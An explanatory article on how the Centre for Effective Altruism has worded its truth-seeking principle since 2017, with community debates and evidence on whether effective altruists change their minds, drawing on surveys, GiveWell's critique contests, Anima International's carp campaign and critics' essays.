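# Open truth-seeking as a stated principle of effective altruism

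## What the principle says and how its wording has changed

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of finding the best ways to help others and putting them into practice, and the movement built on that project. The movement took shape around 2011, bringing together Giving What We Can and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the rationality community of the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members work on problems as different as malaria, factory farming, pandemics and the risks of advanced AI. The movement took its name from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs the movement's introductory website, its main conferences and the EA Forum, an online discussion site.

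CEA defines the movement by a way of thinking because work such as distributing malaria nets and researching AI has little in common. Its 2022 introductory essay listed four values, one of which came to be called "open truthseeking". This means considering many ways to help before settling on any, and being ready to change one's views, even radically, in response to evidence and argument. By November 2025 CEA had replaced the name with "scout mindset", the writer Julia Galef's term for trying to see what is true instead of defending what one already believes. The idea predates both names, and CEA and its chief executive have published at least five wordings of it since 2017, which differ in what they require.

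### The 2016 proposal and the 2017 guiding principles

CEA's first list of principles came out of a 2016 scandal over Intentional Insights, an organisation that had presented itself as part of EA. Members of the movement published an open letter about it, and the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, replied for CEA on 26 October. *Setting Community Norms and Values* (MacAskill 2016) said that the organisation had systematically misled the public, faked grassroots support and hired people in morally dubious ways. MacAskill was most struck by how little its head had been willing to change once the evidence was out. He proposed a set of principles agreed by the whole movement and a community panel that would make recommendations when somebody violated them.

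By 8 March 2017 he had scaled both back. In *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles*, MacAskill (2017) reported readers' worries that a panel might concentrate too much influence in one body, that agreement might prove impossible and the attempt would then lead to squabbling, and that enforcing an official "EA view" could make the movement less flexible. So CEA wrote down its own understanding of EA and invited others to endorse it. It also appointed a panel of four to advise it on its own controversial decisions, whereas the original panel was to have watched over the community. One commenter called the retreat a mistake because it left slow and unpleasant public criticism as the only defence against bad actors. Another, who had helped to write the document on Intentional Insights, preferred the modest version.

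The five guiding principles were commitment to others, scientific mindset, openness, integrity and collaborative spirit. Truth-seeking is not listed separately, but the idea appears in two of them. Under "scientific mindset", the signatories commit to basing their actions on the best available evidence and reasoning, avoiding overconfidence, "seek[ing] out informed critiques of our own views" and taking unusual ideas and rival viewpoints seriously. Under "openness", they decline to commit in advance to any cause, group of beneficiaries or method. They end that entry by promising that if argument or evidence points to a better way of helping than the present one, "we will change our beliefs and actions."

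Nine organisations and five individuals endorsed the text at its launch. The organisations included 80,000 Hours, Animal Charity Evaluators, the Future of Life Institute, the Foundational Research Institute and The Life You Can Save. The individuals were Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, the philosophers Toby Ord and Peter Singer, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A later copy on the Centre for Effective Altruism's site, *What is effective altruism?*, lists eleven organisations, and the new names include Giving What We Can and Effective Giving. Endorsers took on little obligation, since only community norms enforced the text.

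### The 2022 essay and the switch to "scout mindset"

In the summer of 2022, CEA posted a new introductory essay, shortly before a burst of publicity for a MacAskill book. A Forum post from that time, *some updates in ea communications*, listed "truthseeking" among the values and asked readers not to share the essay widely yet, because edits were coming. The copy of *What is effective altruism?* archived on 2 August uses the same label. The paragraph under that label tells readers to consider many ways of helping rather than begin with a commitment to "a certain cause, community or approach". It also tells them to spend serious time reflecting on their beliefs, stay curious about new evidence and arguments, and be ready to change their views "quite radically".

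CEA announced the finished essay in late August. *Announcing a new introduction to effective altruism* credits Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, with the final version, after drafts by several people and some difficulty framing the four values. Todd lists "Open truth-seeking" in 80,000 Hours' *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022). The piece came out in December, but he mentions having written it before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November. The word "open" was therefore added between 2 August and early November 2022, most likely in the August revision.

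The principle's label changed from "Truthseeking" to "Open truthseeking", but its text stayed the same. A local group's adaptation of the revised essay, also called *What is effective altruism?*, repeats the earlier paragraph word for word under the new label. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Our Values* begins its version with the same words but calls the principle "Open-Mindedness".

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) kept a second list, *Core EA principles*, on its organisational website. The list's four entries are scope sensitivity (giving larger benefits more weight), impartiality, scout mindset and recognition of tradeoffs. The page is undated, but a Forum user quoted its entry on scout mindset in full on 22 August 2024, so the wording is at least that old. According to the entry, people become better at helping others when they think clearly together and look for the truth rather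 than defend their own ideas. It adds that humans are naturally bad at this, and that CEA aims to seek the truth and think more clearly.

That same August, Zach Robinson, who had become CEA's chief executive in February, wrote a long statement of direction based on these four principles, *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*. His entry on scout mindset shortens the page's and mentions "being unaware of our biases" as the thing to avoid. He argued that a community built on principles can change its priorities as it learns, and cited survey figures on members who had changed theirs. A footnote mentions that the introductory essay lists "collaborative spirit", so the essay still had its 2022 values then. CEA changed them within the next fifteen months. The essay, now titled *Effective altruism in depth*, describes scout mindset as seeking an accurate picture of the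 world and "staying open to changing our minds" when evidence and reason call for it. It also recommends intellectual humility and testing one's ideas, because people are easily biased.

### What each wording asks for

The table takes the entries on truth-seeking by themselves, leaving aside what the surrounding texts add.

| Text | Seek out critics | Start without a fixed cause | Change beliefs | Change actions | Resist one's own biases |
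|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, March 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a promise | Yes, as a promise | In part: avoid overconfidence |
| Introductory essay, August 2022 | No | Yes | Yes, "quite radically" | No | In part: reflect on one's beliefs |
| Core principles page, by August 2024 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Robinson's list, August 2024 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Introductory essay, by November 2025 | In part: test one's ideas | No | Yes, by staying open to it | No | Yes |

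The largest cuts came before the principle was renamed "scout mindset". Todd's essay had already dropped the instruction to seek out informed critics and the promise to change plans. The renamed version then dropped the demand to begin without a favoured cause, and the essay's current wording no longer suggests that a change of mind might be radical. It does put more emphasis on bias than the earlier texts did.

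The core principles page is weaker still. Its entry is about finding the truth, but it doesn't commit CEA to changing its beliefs or plans. Some of what is missing appears elsewhere on the page. CEA says it promotes principles over conclusions partly because its best guesses about what works may change, and a community focused on principles will be better placed to update. Openness to unusual ideas, which was part of "scientific mindset" in 2017, appears in a second tier of principles about which CEA is "somewhat less confident".

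A defender of the newer texts could call the old promise redundant. The definition of EA, which has barely changed since 2017, already implies that someone trying to find the best ways to help and put them into practice will switch if they come to believe another way is better. But critics can quote an explicit promise and ask an organisation that signed it which plans it has dropped and why. Such questions are useful because an organisation can sincerely believe it is oriented towards the truth and still go for years without redirecting any money.

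### The November 2025 exchange

On 13 November 2025, James Herbert pointed out in *James Herbert's Quick takes*, a thread of short Forum posts he began in 2023, that the essay's list had changed and that, as far as he knew, CEA had not told anyone. He recalled that the 2017 principles had come out of a somewhat deliberative process, with organisations invited to endorse the result, and he thought this was a better way to make such a change. He had no strong view on which list was better, but when pressed he leaned towards the old one, largely because the new one had more jargon.

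Agnes Stenlund replied for CEA five days later. Stenlund could not speak to the choice of principles, but said CEA had updated the essay to match Robinson's post. Stenlund also acknowledged that CEA had accidentally left out a paragraph on collaborative spirit, which it had since restored.

The list that CEA replaced in 2025, from its 2022 essay, had less formal backing than the 2017 principles, which Herbert held up as a model. Organisations had endorsed the 2017 principles, whereas CEA had gathered comments on the 2022 essay but no signatures. Still, CEA had announced the essay with the hope that it would become the "go-to explanation" of EA, and another commenter, Lorenzo Buonanno, agreed that it was odd to change what had become a canonical definition without telling the people it defined.

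Yarrow Bouchard was glad that the old name had been dropped. Bouchard wrote on 14 November that nobody had ever clearly defined "truthseeking", that people disagreed about its meaning, and that on the Forum it was used mainly as an unclear accusation. Someone told they are "not truthseeking" may not know whether they are being accused of lying, biased advocacy or error. Bouchard thought "scout mindset" was much better defined.

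This complaint goes too far as a claim about the essay, since the 2022 paragraph spells out what the value requires. It has some support as a claim about how the word is generally used, even from advocates of truth-seeking. The Forum essay *Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow* was meant to be a grand explanation of why truth-seeking comes first, but its author admits that it ended up as "mostly a bunch of pointers to facets of truthseeking". The complaint is also somewhat ironic, because in 2017 one of the drafters of the guiding principles wrote that the best way to endorse them was to refer to them when disagreements arose.

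Bouchard at first preferred the new term, but three days later he liked "scientific mindset" a lot more than either of the other two labels. Herbert had used it in his own draft of an ideal list, where it means treating beliefs as hypotheses, actively seeking disconfirming evidence and following arguments even when they threaten projects one cares about. Bouchard also joined the call for a consultation.

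### Is "scout mindset" any clearer?

Galef distinguishes two motives for reasoning, which she calls soldier mindset and scout mindset. A person in soldier mindset defends a position and treats opposing arguments as attacks to repel. Scout mindset is the desire to see a situation accurately, whether or not the news is welcome, like a scout sent to map the ground. Soldier mindset is close to what psychologists call motivated reasoning.

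The distinction between scout and soldier mindset may not capture what matters for finding the truth. Forum users argued about this in August 2024 in *What do you view as core EA principles?*, a thread opened by leillustrations (2024). The user titotal offered the criminal trial as a counterexample, since both lawyers are soldiers by profession and yet trials often find the truth. Titotal also noted that a person with pure motives may use terrible methods, and would have named honesty, evidence-based reasoning and the testing of ideas in place of scout mindset.

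Another user, tobycrisford, replied that titotal had merged the question of how an individual should form accurate opinions with the question of how to design a process that reaches accurate decisions and that the public will trust. Trials are adversarial, tobycrisford argued, because a single impartial judge would have too much room for corruption. Titotal conceded the point about trust and used it to argue for adversarial systems. Because people are poor judges of their own impartiality, titotal wrote, a system that sets committed advocates against each other can do better than one that relies on everybody's good intentions. Much of science has worked that way, with researchers who badly wanted their own theory to win.

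Tobycrisford's distinction is sound, but the term still does not work as a principle for a movement. A movement has to answer both questions, and scout mindset addresses only the first. The 2017 instruction to seek out informed critiques at least suggested a process, and an outsider could check whether anyone had followed it. Motives are much harder to check, so an accusation of soldier mindset is about as difficult to prove or rebut as an accusation of not being truthseeking. Sympathetic readers also do not all interpret the phrase the same way. In the same thread, the user katriel equated it with "evidence orientation", which is closer to the scientific mindset of 2017 than to the scout metaphor.

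On 22 August 2024, the Forum user Arepo made a broader complaint in a comment under Robinson's statement. All four core principles seemed to Arepo "more like applause lights than practical statements of intent", meaning phrases that invite approval without committing the speaker to anything. Arepo thought recognising tradeoffs sounded like something that would happen anyway, and that scout mindset seemed to add nothing because nobody can do much good without thinking carefully. Arepo could not tell from the principles what to expect of CEA, and wanted the list to include transparency.

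Chris Leong replied that other EA writing sets out the details and that Robinson was deliberately drawing general principles from existing practice. Leong added that a clearly stated direction was itself an improvement, because people could coordinate around it and criticise it. Arepo knew of no such writing that would help to predict CEA's behaviour, and said it would help if CEA published the case for and against changes to the Forum, explained any hire made without open competition, and released the cost-benefit calculations behind controversial purchases. Robinson answered that the principles concern what an organisation wants to achieve, whereas transparency is part of how it goes about it, where organisations may reasonably differ. Sarah Cheng, who worked on the Forum at CEA and wrote in a personal capacity, said that the statement was about promoting principles over particular causes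 and was never meant to convey CEA's principles as an organisation.

These replies concede most of Arepo's points. They defend the list as a description of the community CEA hopes to cultivate, and such a description would not predict what CEA itself would do. The ambition was larger in 2017, when MacAskill said one use of the guiding principles would be to give the community a shared language for holding CEA accountable. Robinson's remarks about CEA's funders and its emphasis on AI would have been a better guide to CEA's conduct in 2024 than the four principles.

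## The case that effective altruists do change their minds

Defenders of EA can admit that CEA's principles have become vaguer and still argue that people in the movement follow them. The best evidence for this is how members and organisations responded to good arguments against their plans.

### Why CEA promotes principles over causes

The Centre for Effective Altruism is more confident in its core principles than in most or all of the projects that EAs pursue, so it wants a community that can drop its current best guesses. If it recruited people to a single project, many would be attached to that project when a better one came along. People who joined for the principles have committed to looking for the best projects, so in theory they should find it easier to move on.

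Robinson added a social argument in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*. Someone who joins an anti-malaria campaign will mostly meet people who already think malaria is worth working on. In EA, the same person meets people who share their values but have concluded that they should work on something else, which Robinson thinks invites them to question their own choice. He wrote that hundreds of people had tested one another's ideas and changed the focus of their work. He also credited scout mindset and attention to neglected problems for the movement's early interest in pandemics and its campaigns for farmed animals.

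This works best when different causes are evenly represented, and by Robinson's own figures they are not. A third of the main-stage content at CEA's 2023 conferences covered questions that cut across causes. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential), 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare. A newcomer who cared about malaria would have heard many more challenges to that choice than a newcomer who cared about AI.

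### How many people change cause

If Robinson is right, many people should end up with a different cause from the one that brought them in. In the *EA Survey 2019*, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that analyses the movement's annual survey, asked respondents whether the cause they most prioritised when they first got involved was different from their current one. Of the 2,513 self-identified EAs in the sample, 1,944 answered, and 42% of those said it was. Even if everyone who skipped the question had kept the same cause, nearly a third of the sample would have changed.

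Of the 784 people who named their old cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change, the next most common answer. Rethink Priorities used another question to infer which causes people had switched to. That question made respondents pick one of five broad areas, and just over half of those who had switched picked the long-term future, which includes existential risk. Few people seem to have switched to global poverty. Among those who picked it, 84% had never changed cause, compared with 45% of those who picked the long-term future.

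Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* shows the same pattern. Average support for global poverty had fallen across successive surveys and support for AI risk and animal welfare had risen, although global poverty still had the highest rating. These averages are weaker evidence of changed minds than the answers to the 2019 question, because they also shift when people with different views join.

The 42% figure has no comparison group, since nobody put the same question to supporters of ordinary charities. It also leaves out everyone who had quit. Someone who examined the case for EA and rejected it has changed their mind more radically than someone who switched their focus from malaria to pandemics, but is unlikely to fill in the survey. People who left because they disliked the turn towards AI are missing too, so those who remain look more united than the original membership was. Respondents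 also had to recall what they used to think. Some may have remembered their old views as closer to their present ones than they were, while others may have exaggerated the change.

A bigger problem is that respondents were asked which cause they had left, but not why. Someone who worked through the arguments and someone who drifted towards the concerns of new friends and possible employers would give the same answer. Highly engaged respondents were more likely to have switched, which fits both explanations, because they had spent more time with the arguments and with the people who believed them. The switching went in one direction, but that doesn't settle the matter either, since it could have come from a single strong argument or from deference, where people adopt a view because someone they trust holds it.

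### Do EAs score higher on open-mindedness?

Psychologists have found conflicting results when comparing EAs with other people on a scale of "actively open-minded thinking", which measures how far people agree that they should revise their beliefs when the evidence goes against them.

The more favourable evidence comes from a study by Matti Wilks, Jessica McCurdy and Paul Bloom, which Kara-Yakoubian (2024) described in *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*. They surveyed 294 people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income, and 240 other people from the same countries. The pledgers scored higher on open-minded thinking and on "need for cognition", the enjoyment of hard thinking. Kara-Yakoubian does not report how large the gaps were. The researchers did not measure income or social status, either of which may explain part of the difference.

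In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) compared 119 EAs with 176 members of the general population and found no significant difference in open-minded thinking. The EAs did, however, score higher on need for cognition and on two tests with right and wrong answers. One test uses questions whose obvious answer is wrong, and the other covers common errors of judgement.

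Both results could be right if the true difference is small. Law and colleagues had hoped to recruit 319 EAs but got 206, and then excluded 87 of them, mostly for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address with another respondent. With the remaining groups, they would probably have detected a difference of about a third of a standard deviation or more, but they could easily have missed a smaller one.

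Neither team observed anyone changing their mind. The open-mindedness scale measures people's attitudes toward revising beliefs, and members of a movement that praises the habit have good reason to endorse it, so the null result is rather surprising. The reasoning tests are harder to game. But someone who can override a first hunch about a puzzle may still defend a cause they have built a career on, and people can use reasoning skills to defend a belief as well as to test it. A direct test would record EAs' estimates on a disputed question, show them strong evidence against those estimates, and compare how much they changed their estimates with how much other people did.

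### Paying for criticism

Organisations that publish their calculations are easier to check. GiveWell bases its charity recommendations largely on cost-effectiveness estimates, and in July 2022 three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing, criticised its estimate for deworming. GiveWell had assumed that the economic benefits of treating children for parasitic worms stay constant, and the researchers argued that they fade. The institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022* reports that accounting for this would cut the total economic benefit by 60%, enough to push nearly all of GiveWell's recommended deworming charities below its funding bar.

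GiveWell partly accepted the criticism. Its best guess was that the correction would lower its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and it calculated that the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. It gave the institute $20,000 and credited the critique with inspiring a public contest.

GiveWell's *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* set a deadline of 31 October 2022 and required each entry to propose a change that could make a material difference to GiveWell's conclusions. GiveWell judged the 49 entries itself. It awarded two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and $500 to each of the other 39 entrants. Including the payment to the institute, it spent $119,500 on critiques.

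One of the first prizes went to Noah Haber for a criticism of how GiveWell ranks programmes. Every estimate contains some error, and a programme is more likely to come top when the error is in its favour. The more uncertain the estimate, the bigger that error can be. A funder who picks the highest estimates will therefore tend to put too much money into programmes with weak evidence, some of which are worse than the ones it passed over. This is known as the optimizer's curse. GiveWell admitted that people had raised the issue before and that it had never fully addressed it. It said it should consider a more systematic approach, but doubted Haber's remedy of running repeated simulations over the whole range of uncertainty, partly because outsiders would find the models harder to follow.

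Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won the other first prize for a review of GiveWell's figures on water chlorination. GiveWell expected their work to change its estimate for one programme, Dispensers for Safe Water, by "very roughly 5 to 10%". It rejected their proposal to add a particular study to its analysis because it found the study's implied effect implausible. It thought the contest might shift money between programmes but probably wouldn't change which charities it recommended.

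These were forecasts, made in December 2022 while GiveWell was still sorting through about 100 separate suggestions. GiveWell publicly quantified its probable mistakes, which few charities do, but the forecasts don't show whether it moved any grants. It was also slow to publish one correction. Several contest entrants had criticised a confusing malaria calculation that GiveWell already knew was badly structured and had fixed in its unpublished internal version months earlier.

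A broader contest on the EA Forum that same summer accepted criticism of anything in EA. *Announcing a contest* (2022) offered $100,000, with $20,000 for each top entry. The panel, which included several people affiliated with CEA, awarded $120,000 to 31 of the 341 submissions. Panellists stepped aside where they had a conflict of interest. The winners included a critique of CEA's own community-building work. Another winner argued that Open Philanthropy, a large EA-inspired funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had spent $200 million on criminal justice reform that did less good than its grants in global health. The panel also gave prizes to work on ethics and on AI forecasting.

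The panel could not make the organisations act on the arguments it rewarded. Its prizes were also a poor guide to which criticisms would affect funding. The deworming critique, which has the clearest link to funding of any entry, received an honourable mention and $1,000. The panel's largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for a review of GiveWell's whole model and a companion piece on uncertainty. GiveWell gave the review an honourable mention in its own contest.

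### The carp campaign

The animal advocacy group Anima International suspended a popular campaign against the sale of live carp in Poland. Many Polish families buy a live carp before Christmas and kill it at home. Shops and markets sell about two million of these fish a year, often from crowded, dirty tanks, and some customers carry them home without water. The campaign by Anima and its allies had some success, and in 2019 seven supermarket chains promised to stop selling live fish.

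While planning for 2021, the campaign's new manager, Weronika Żurek, came across reports that Poles were switching to other fish at Christmas, including salmon. Carp live mostly on grain and soy, whereas farmed salmon eat other fish. The team scaled back its work that Christmas and commissioned a representative poll. About a quarter of respondents planned to buy live carp. Of these, 47% said they would buy frozen carp if they couldn't get a live one, 24% salmon and 21% trout.

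The team then estimated the effect of persuading 1% of live-carp buyers to choose the same weight of salmon. Since a salmon weighs about twice as much as a carp, 10,000 salmon would replace 20,000 carp. A salmon eats around 147 fish before slaughter, while a carp eats about one. After adding the fish that die early on farms and the feed those fish eat, the team estimated 187 deaths per salmon sold and 8 per carp. The switch would therefore increase the number of fish killed from 160,000 to 1.87 million.

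This counts deaths and doesn't show that the salmon involve more suffering. A carp that goes home in a plastic bag may well suffer more than a farmed salmon, but the small fish that become salmon feed often take hours to die from crushing or suffocation. Anima left these differences out and hoped that its low figure of 1% would make up for them. It also doubted that people would do what they told the pollsters, and thought it would be a mistake to treat the model as strong evidence. Its most experienced campaigners were the least persuaded by the numbers. Anima could not tell whether they understood social change better or were reluctant to write off past work.

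Anima nonetheless suspended the campaign indefinitely, disbanded the team and moved the resources elsewhere. This was easier because most retailers had already stopped selling live carp, other groups were still working on the issue, and Anima spent far more on its other programmes. But Anima also expected to lose some donors, and feared that grantmakers would rate it lower for spending less on fish. It published its reasoning anyway, including on the EA Forum.

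Anima changed its actions as well as its beliefs, keeping a promise that appears in the 2017 guiding principles but not in the later wordings. It also looked for evidence against its own work, and asked another organisation, the Aquatic Life Institute, to research the link between carp sales and fish feed. It invited criticism from the public only after it had decided. It never reconsidered its commitment to animals, and to fish in particular, so the 2022 essay's advice to begin without a favoured cause played no part in the decision.

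Humánny pokrok, a Slovak organisation that had modelled its campaign against live carp sales on the Polish one, considered the same argument and decided differently. Żurek's questions had led the group to reconsider, but it chose to continue with some adjustments because the Slovak campaign had not yet won the retailer commitments and public support that the Polish one had. Martin Smrek, replying to Anima on the group's behalf, wrote that it would probably have stopped too if it had made that much progress.

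## The case that the community falls short of the principle

Critics within the movement usually complain that EAs profess truth-seeking but avoid facts that would reflect badly on a favoured cause or the movement itself. Few accuse EAs of rejecting the principle.

### An early charge of dishonesty

The writer Sarah Constantin made this complaint in her essay "EA Has A Lying Problem", about two months before CEA launched its guiding principles. She quoted comments by EAs on forums and Facebook as signs that the community did not value honesty enough. Todd had urged critics to consult EA organisations before publishing. Robert Wiblin had taken the Giving What We Can pledge but, as Constantin read him, did not think it bound his future self. An animal advocate had defended estimates of leafleting's value with studies that Constantin thought counted against it.

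Constantin (2017) soon withdrew some of this in *Response to Criticism*, conceding that none of the quotations were lies and that she had exaggerated Todd's view. Todd had replied that talking to an organisation before criticising it is a way to check facts, not to seek permission, and that false criticism had destroyed organisations before. Constantin still thought the practice would favour critics on good terms with the people they write about. She also defended picking the worst examples to raise a suspicion. After the Intentional Insights scandal, she thought it fair to ask whether the community had a climate that sheltered people like those behind it.

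Constantin's best argument was about how errors grow. If people exaggerate the merits of the charity they think best, and encourage their converts to do the same, nothing corrects a mistaken choice, and a popular bad idea can end up with most of the money. Mutual criticism prevents this. One defender replied on the Forum that such criticism was already working, since people had challenged all of her examples at the time. Constantin was impressed by how directly EAs had answered her.

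### Vegan advocacy and nutrition

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a blogger known for checking the factual claims in nonfiction books, thought this kind of correction was failing. In September 2023 she wrote that EA was better at truth-seeking than most comparable groups but fell far short of its own standards. Her example was vegan advocacy within EA. She had been testing vegans for nutritional deficiencies and writing about the results, and she believed that advocates had made the subject too burdensome to discuss.

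The most blatant obstruction she described was telling people not to say true things because of the consequences. She attributed this view to Martín Soto, who had objected to her first study. Other commenters attacked claims she had explicitly disowned, then stopped replying when she pointed this out. One argued with her over more than 13 comments before it became clear that he disagreed with little of what she had said about nutrition, only with how much it mattered. She would have counted any one such exchange as a success, but she thought that together they placed a heavy burden on anyone who raised the subject.

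Van Nostrand was especially annoyed by people who cited sources they would not defend. A data scientist at a plant-based meat company had argued on the Forum that cats can live on vegan food. She checked the review article that looked like his best source and found that only four of the studies it covered, with 39 subjects between them, had used blood tests. He conceded that the review did not make a strong case and offered another paper. When she objected to that too, he fell back on an argument from biochemistry that he could have made at the start.

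Van Nostrand's most serious example was Animal Charity Evaluators, which had recommended leafleting for years on the basis of numbers that she and many others had criticised. As she remembered it, the group admitted that its evaluation was imperfect and said it would add a disclaimer, but added it only after a hostile article appeared in late 2016. If her memory is right, bad publicity achieved more in a few weeks or months than criticism from allies had in a year or more.

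Van Nostrand blamed the wider community for letting this go on. The top comment on one of her posts defended vegan advocacy as no worse than advertising for fast food or breakfast cereal, and she was shocked that no vegan advocate objected. She wrote that EAs had stopped discussing the practical difficulties of veganism publicly on Facebook and instead complained to each other in private. Newcomers heard the moral argument without the nutritional advice, and some suffered as a result. Nobody could say how many, because the people who might have reported problems had learned to keep quiet.

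She did include some counterexamples. In one, a Forum user asked whether to hold back bad reviews of vegan restaurants for the sake of the animals, and the commenters overwhelmingly said no.

### How well her evidence holds up

Soto replied that Van Nostrand had misrepresented him in three ways. She had written that he thought badly planned veganism was a "made-up problem", although he had discussed how to reduce it. She had described him as weighing harm to careless vegans against harm to animals, when his main worry was that the community would get used to ignoring inconvenient ethical questions. He also denied wanting to suppress the topic. He was happy for her to test vegans, but objected to her drawing shaky conclusions from the results and broadcasting them in a way that singled out veganism.

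Soto is right about the first point. A user of LessWrong, the rationality community's main discussion site, compared Van Nostrand's account with Soto's comments and found the "made-up problem" claim clearly false. This reader also thought other parts of the account were off, and voted against the post in the site's review of past writing. Soto's third point is harder to judge. He did want less publicity for a real problem because of its possible effects, which is roughly what Van Nostrand had accused him of. But he never asked her to abandon the subject, and people often object to how someone presents true facts. The LessWrong reader noted that Van Nostrand had made a similar objection to something of MacAskill's.

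Van Nostrand also had to correct her account of a large study of diet and mortality among Seventh-day Adventists. She had written that vegan women did worse than every other group except women who ate meat freely. A commenter pointed out that the differences among women were too small to support any ranking. In the whole sample, vegans had a death rate about 15% lower than meat-eaters, though the margin of error just included no difference. She then added that most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise, and that her real complaint was that people had cited a weak study as strong evidence. The commenter also denied doing that. She linked to this dispute and to Soto's from the post, so readers could at least check for themselves.

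It is unclear how far Van Nostrand's examples generalise. Most came from comments on her own posts, and she did not try to collect a representative sample. One critic argued that accusing a whole sub-community of not seeking the truth required far more evidence. Van Nostrand answered that good comments do not cancel out bad ones, especially when nobody confronts the bad ones directly. That supports her claim that writing about vegan nutrition was exhausting, but it does not show how many EA vegans behaved this way or whether people who write about other EA causes get the same treatment. One committed vegan advocate shared her frustration "exactly" but could not decide whether the problem was worse among vegans or whether most of what any community produces is bad.

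### Truth-seeking as the first principle

In 2024 Van Nostrand made the case more generally in *Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles grow*. She wrote that a person trying to improve the world without enough contact with reality might as well push buttons at random, and that all principles that judge actions by their results therefore depend on truth-seeking.

This argument alone is not enough to support her conclusion. An altruist could agree that accurate beliefs are essential and still think that another month of checking would do less good than a month of work.

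Van Nostrand has a better argument, which is that people who compromise on truth may not notice what they lose. She imagines a doctor who believes in a cancer drug and wants regulators to approve it. If he lies about the side effects but keeps track of the real figures, he may discover that the drug is too dangerous even by his own standards. If he unconsciously rounds the figures down, he will probably never find out. So people who think they are giving up a little accuracy for a lot of good may have lost the information they need to judge whether the trade is worthwhile.

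She made a similar point about deference. She does not object to relying on other people. For example, she lets a friend who follows the laptop market choose her laptops. She calls this delegating, and thinks it works if people know they are doing it, tell others, check surprising or important claims, and consult more than one person. She uses "deferring" to mean adopting someone else's conclusion without these precautions.

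People who defer to a leader without learning the leader's reasons cannot tell how new evidence bears on their shared conclusion. For example, someone might work on a problem because a respected leader considers it the most important one, then find a fact that seems to count against it. The leader may already know the fact, may think it irrelevant, or might change course completely on hearing it, and the follower cannot tell which. Van Nostrand thinks such people end up either unable to change their minds or agreeing with whoever last sounded confident. People who defer without saying so also mislead everyone else. If ten people repeat one leader's view as their own, an observer will count eleven independent opinions.

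Van Nostrand thinks EA makes this worse by pushing people towards the world's most important problem, which may be too large for them to understand. She advised them to choose projects they can understand.

Before publishing the essay, Van Nostrand sent a draft to everyone she criticised, as Todd had recommended in 2017. She reported in *Elizabeth's Quick takes* that many replied within hours and only three organisations had not answered after a week. The replies led her to drop two examples and clarify two others, which she thought improved the post. This supports Todd's side of the earlier argument and also suggests that EA organisations take criticism more seriously than she feared.

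### Leaving and staying

By then she had given up on the movement. *Why I quit effective altruism, and why Timothy Telleen-Lawton is staying* (2024) introduces a podcast episode in which she and her friend Telleen-Lawton each tried to persuade the other to switch sides. She had announced her departure on Facebook about five months earlier, around May 2024. Telleen-Lawton wrote in his own post about the episode, *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?*, that she left when she felt her "cries of alarm kept falling on deaf ears".

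Telleen-Lawton said that her experience would have made him leave too. He stayed because he thought EA was ready for a renaissance. He planned to challenge the movement to meet his standards of integrity, and to leave if he lost hope that it would.

Some listeners wanted more evidence. One complained that the episode had little specific discussion and that it was unclear where to find any apart from the post on vegans. Van Nostrand had said in the recording that she wrote her evidence down beforehand. The same listener had been a vegetarian in EA circles, had heard about the nutritional risks mostly from other EAs, and had got tested for iron deficiency after reading her work. This is some evidence against her view that the community hides the problem, and also evidence that her warnings had an effect.

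A board member of Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for EA organisations, told Van Nostrand that he read nearly everything she wrote and sometimes cited it to other leaders. But he admitted that he saw the movement's problems more clearly than any solutions. She answered that she would not assume she had influence she could not see, and that if EA's leaders wanted her approval, they could show her the evidence. The movement did give her some support, however. *Can we rescue Effective Altruism?* (2025), the introduction to a second episode about how to repair the movement, thanks EA's own Infrastructure Fund for helping to pay for the work.

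### What may outweigh open inquiry

Constantin admitted that part of her disagreement with EA was about values. She is a virtue ethicist who considers honesty more binding than charity, and she apologised for not saying so earlier. An EA who openly ranks honesty below saving lives disagrees with her, whereas one who claims to put honesty first and then hides an awkward finding fails by their own standards.

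Holly Elmore, a member of the movement, disagreed openly in 2017. A later Forum post linking to Constantin's essay, *EA has a lying problem*, quotes her reply. Elmore asked whether it might be better to win more life-saving donations by swaying people who are easily persuaded than to win fewer by gentler and more respectful means. She also thought that movements like EA usually die when insiders pick them apart, so keeping this one alive "might be worth some compromises". If the donations do save lives, someone who refuses to compromise has to justify that to the people who would have been helped.

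The usual answer is that people underestimate the harm dishonesty does, even when they try to allow for it. Van Nostrand gives the example of an early CEA grant programme that told many rejected applicants it had run short of money, when it had spent less than planned. CEA was dismayed when fewer people applied to the next round.

In the comments on *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?*, one user said they would rather give the next million dollars to animal welfare than to a foundation for improving how EAs reason. The lapses Van Nostrand described did not seem serious enough to them, but they would reconsider if someone documented many more. Telleen-Lawton replied that integrity should come before impact until the movement can handle power. He thought it had not been ready for the power it had when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and a major EA donor, was at his height. The two disagreed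 partly about priorities and partly about how much integrity EA already has, and more evidence could settle the second question.

In June 2024 Forum users argued over Manifest, a forecasting conference whose speakers included Richard Hanania. Hanania, a political writer, had published racist articles under a pseudonym years earlier and has since disowned them. The best argument for inviting him is that organisers who admit only respectable speakers let public opinion decide which ideas they hear, and some of EA's own ideas once sounded absurd. The best argument against inviting him is that people whom such a speaker has demeaned will stay away and the conference will lose what they know, while anyone who wants to examine his views can read them. Both arguments appeal to open inquiry, so two people who rank it first could still disagree about whether to invite him. But someone who would exclude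 him only to protect the movement's standing with donors or officials is putting reputation ahead of inquiry.

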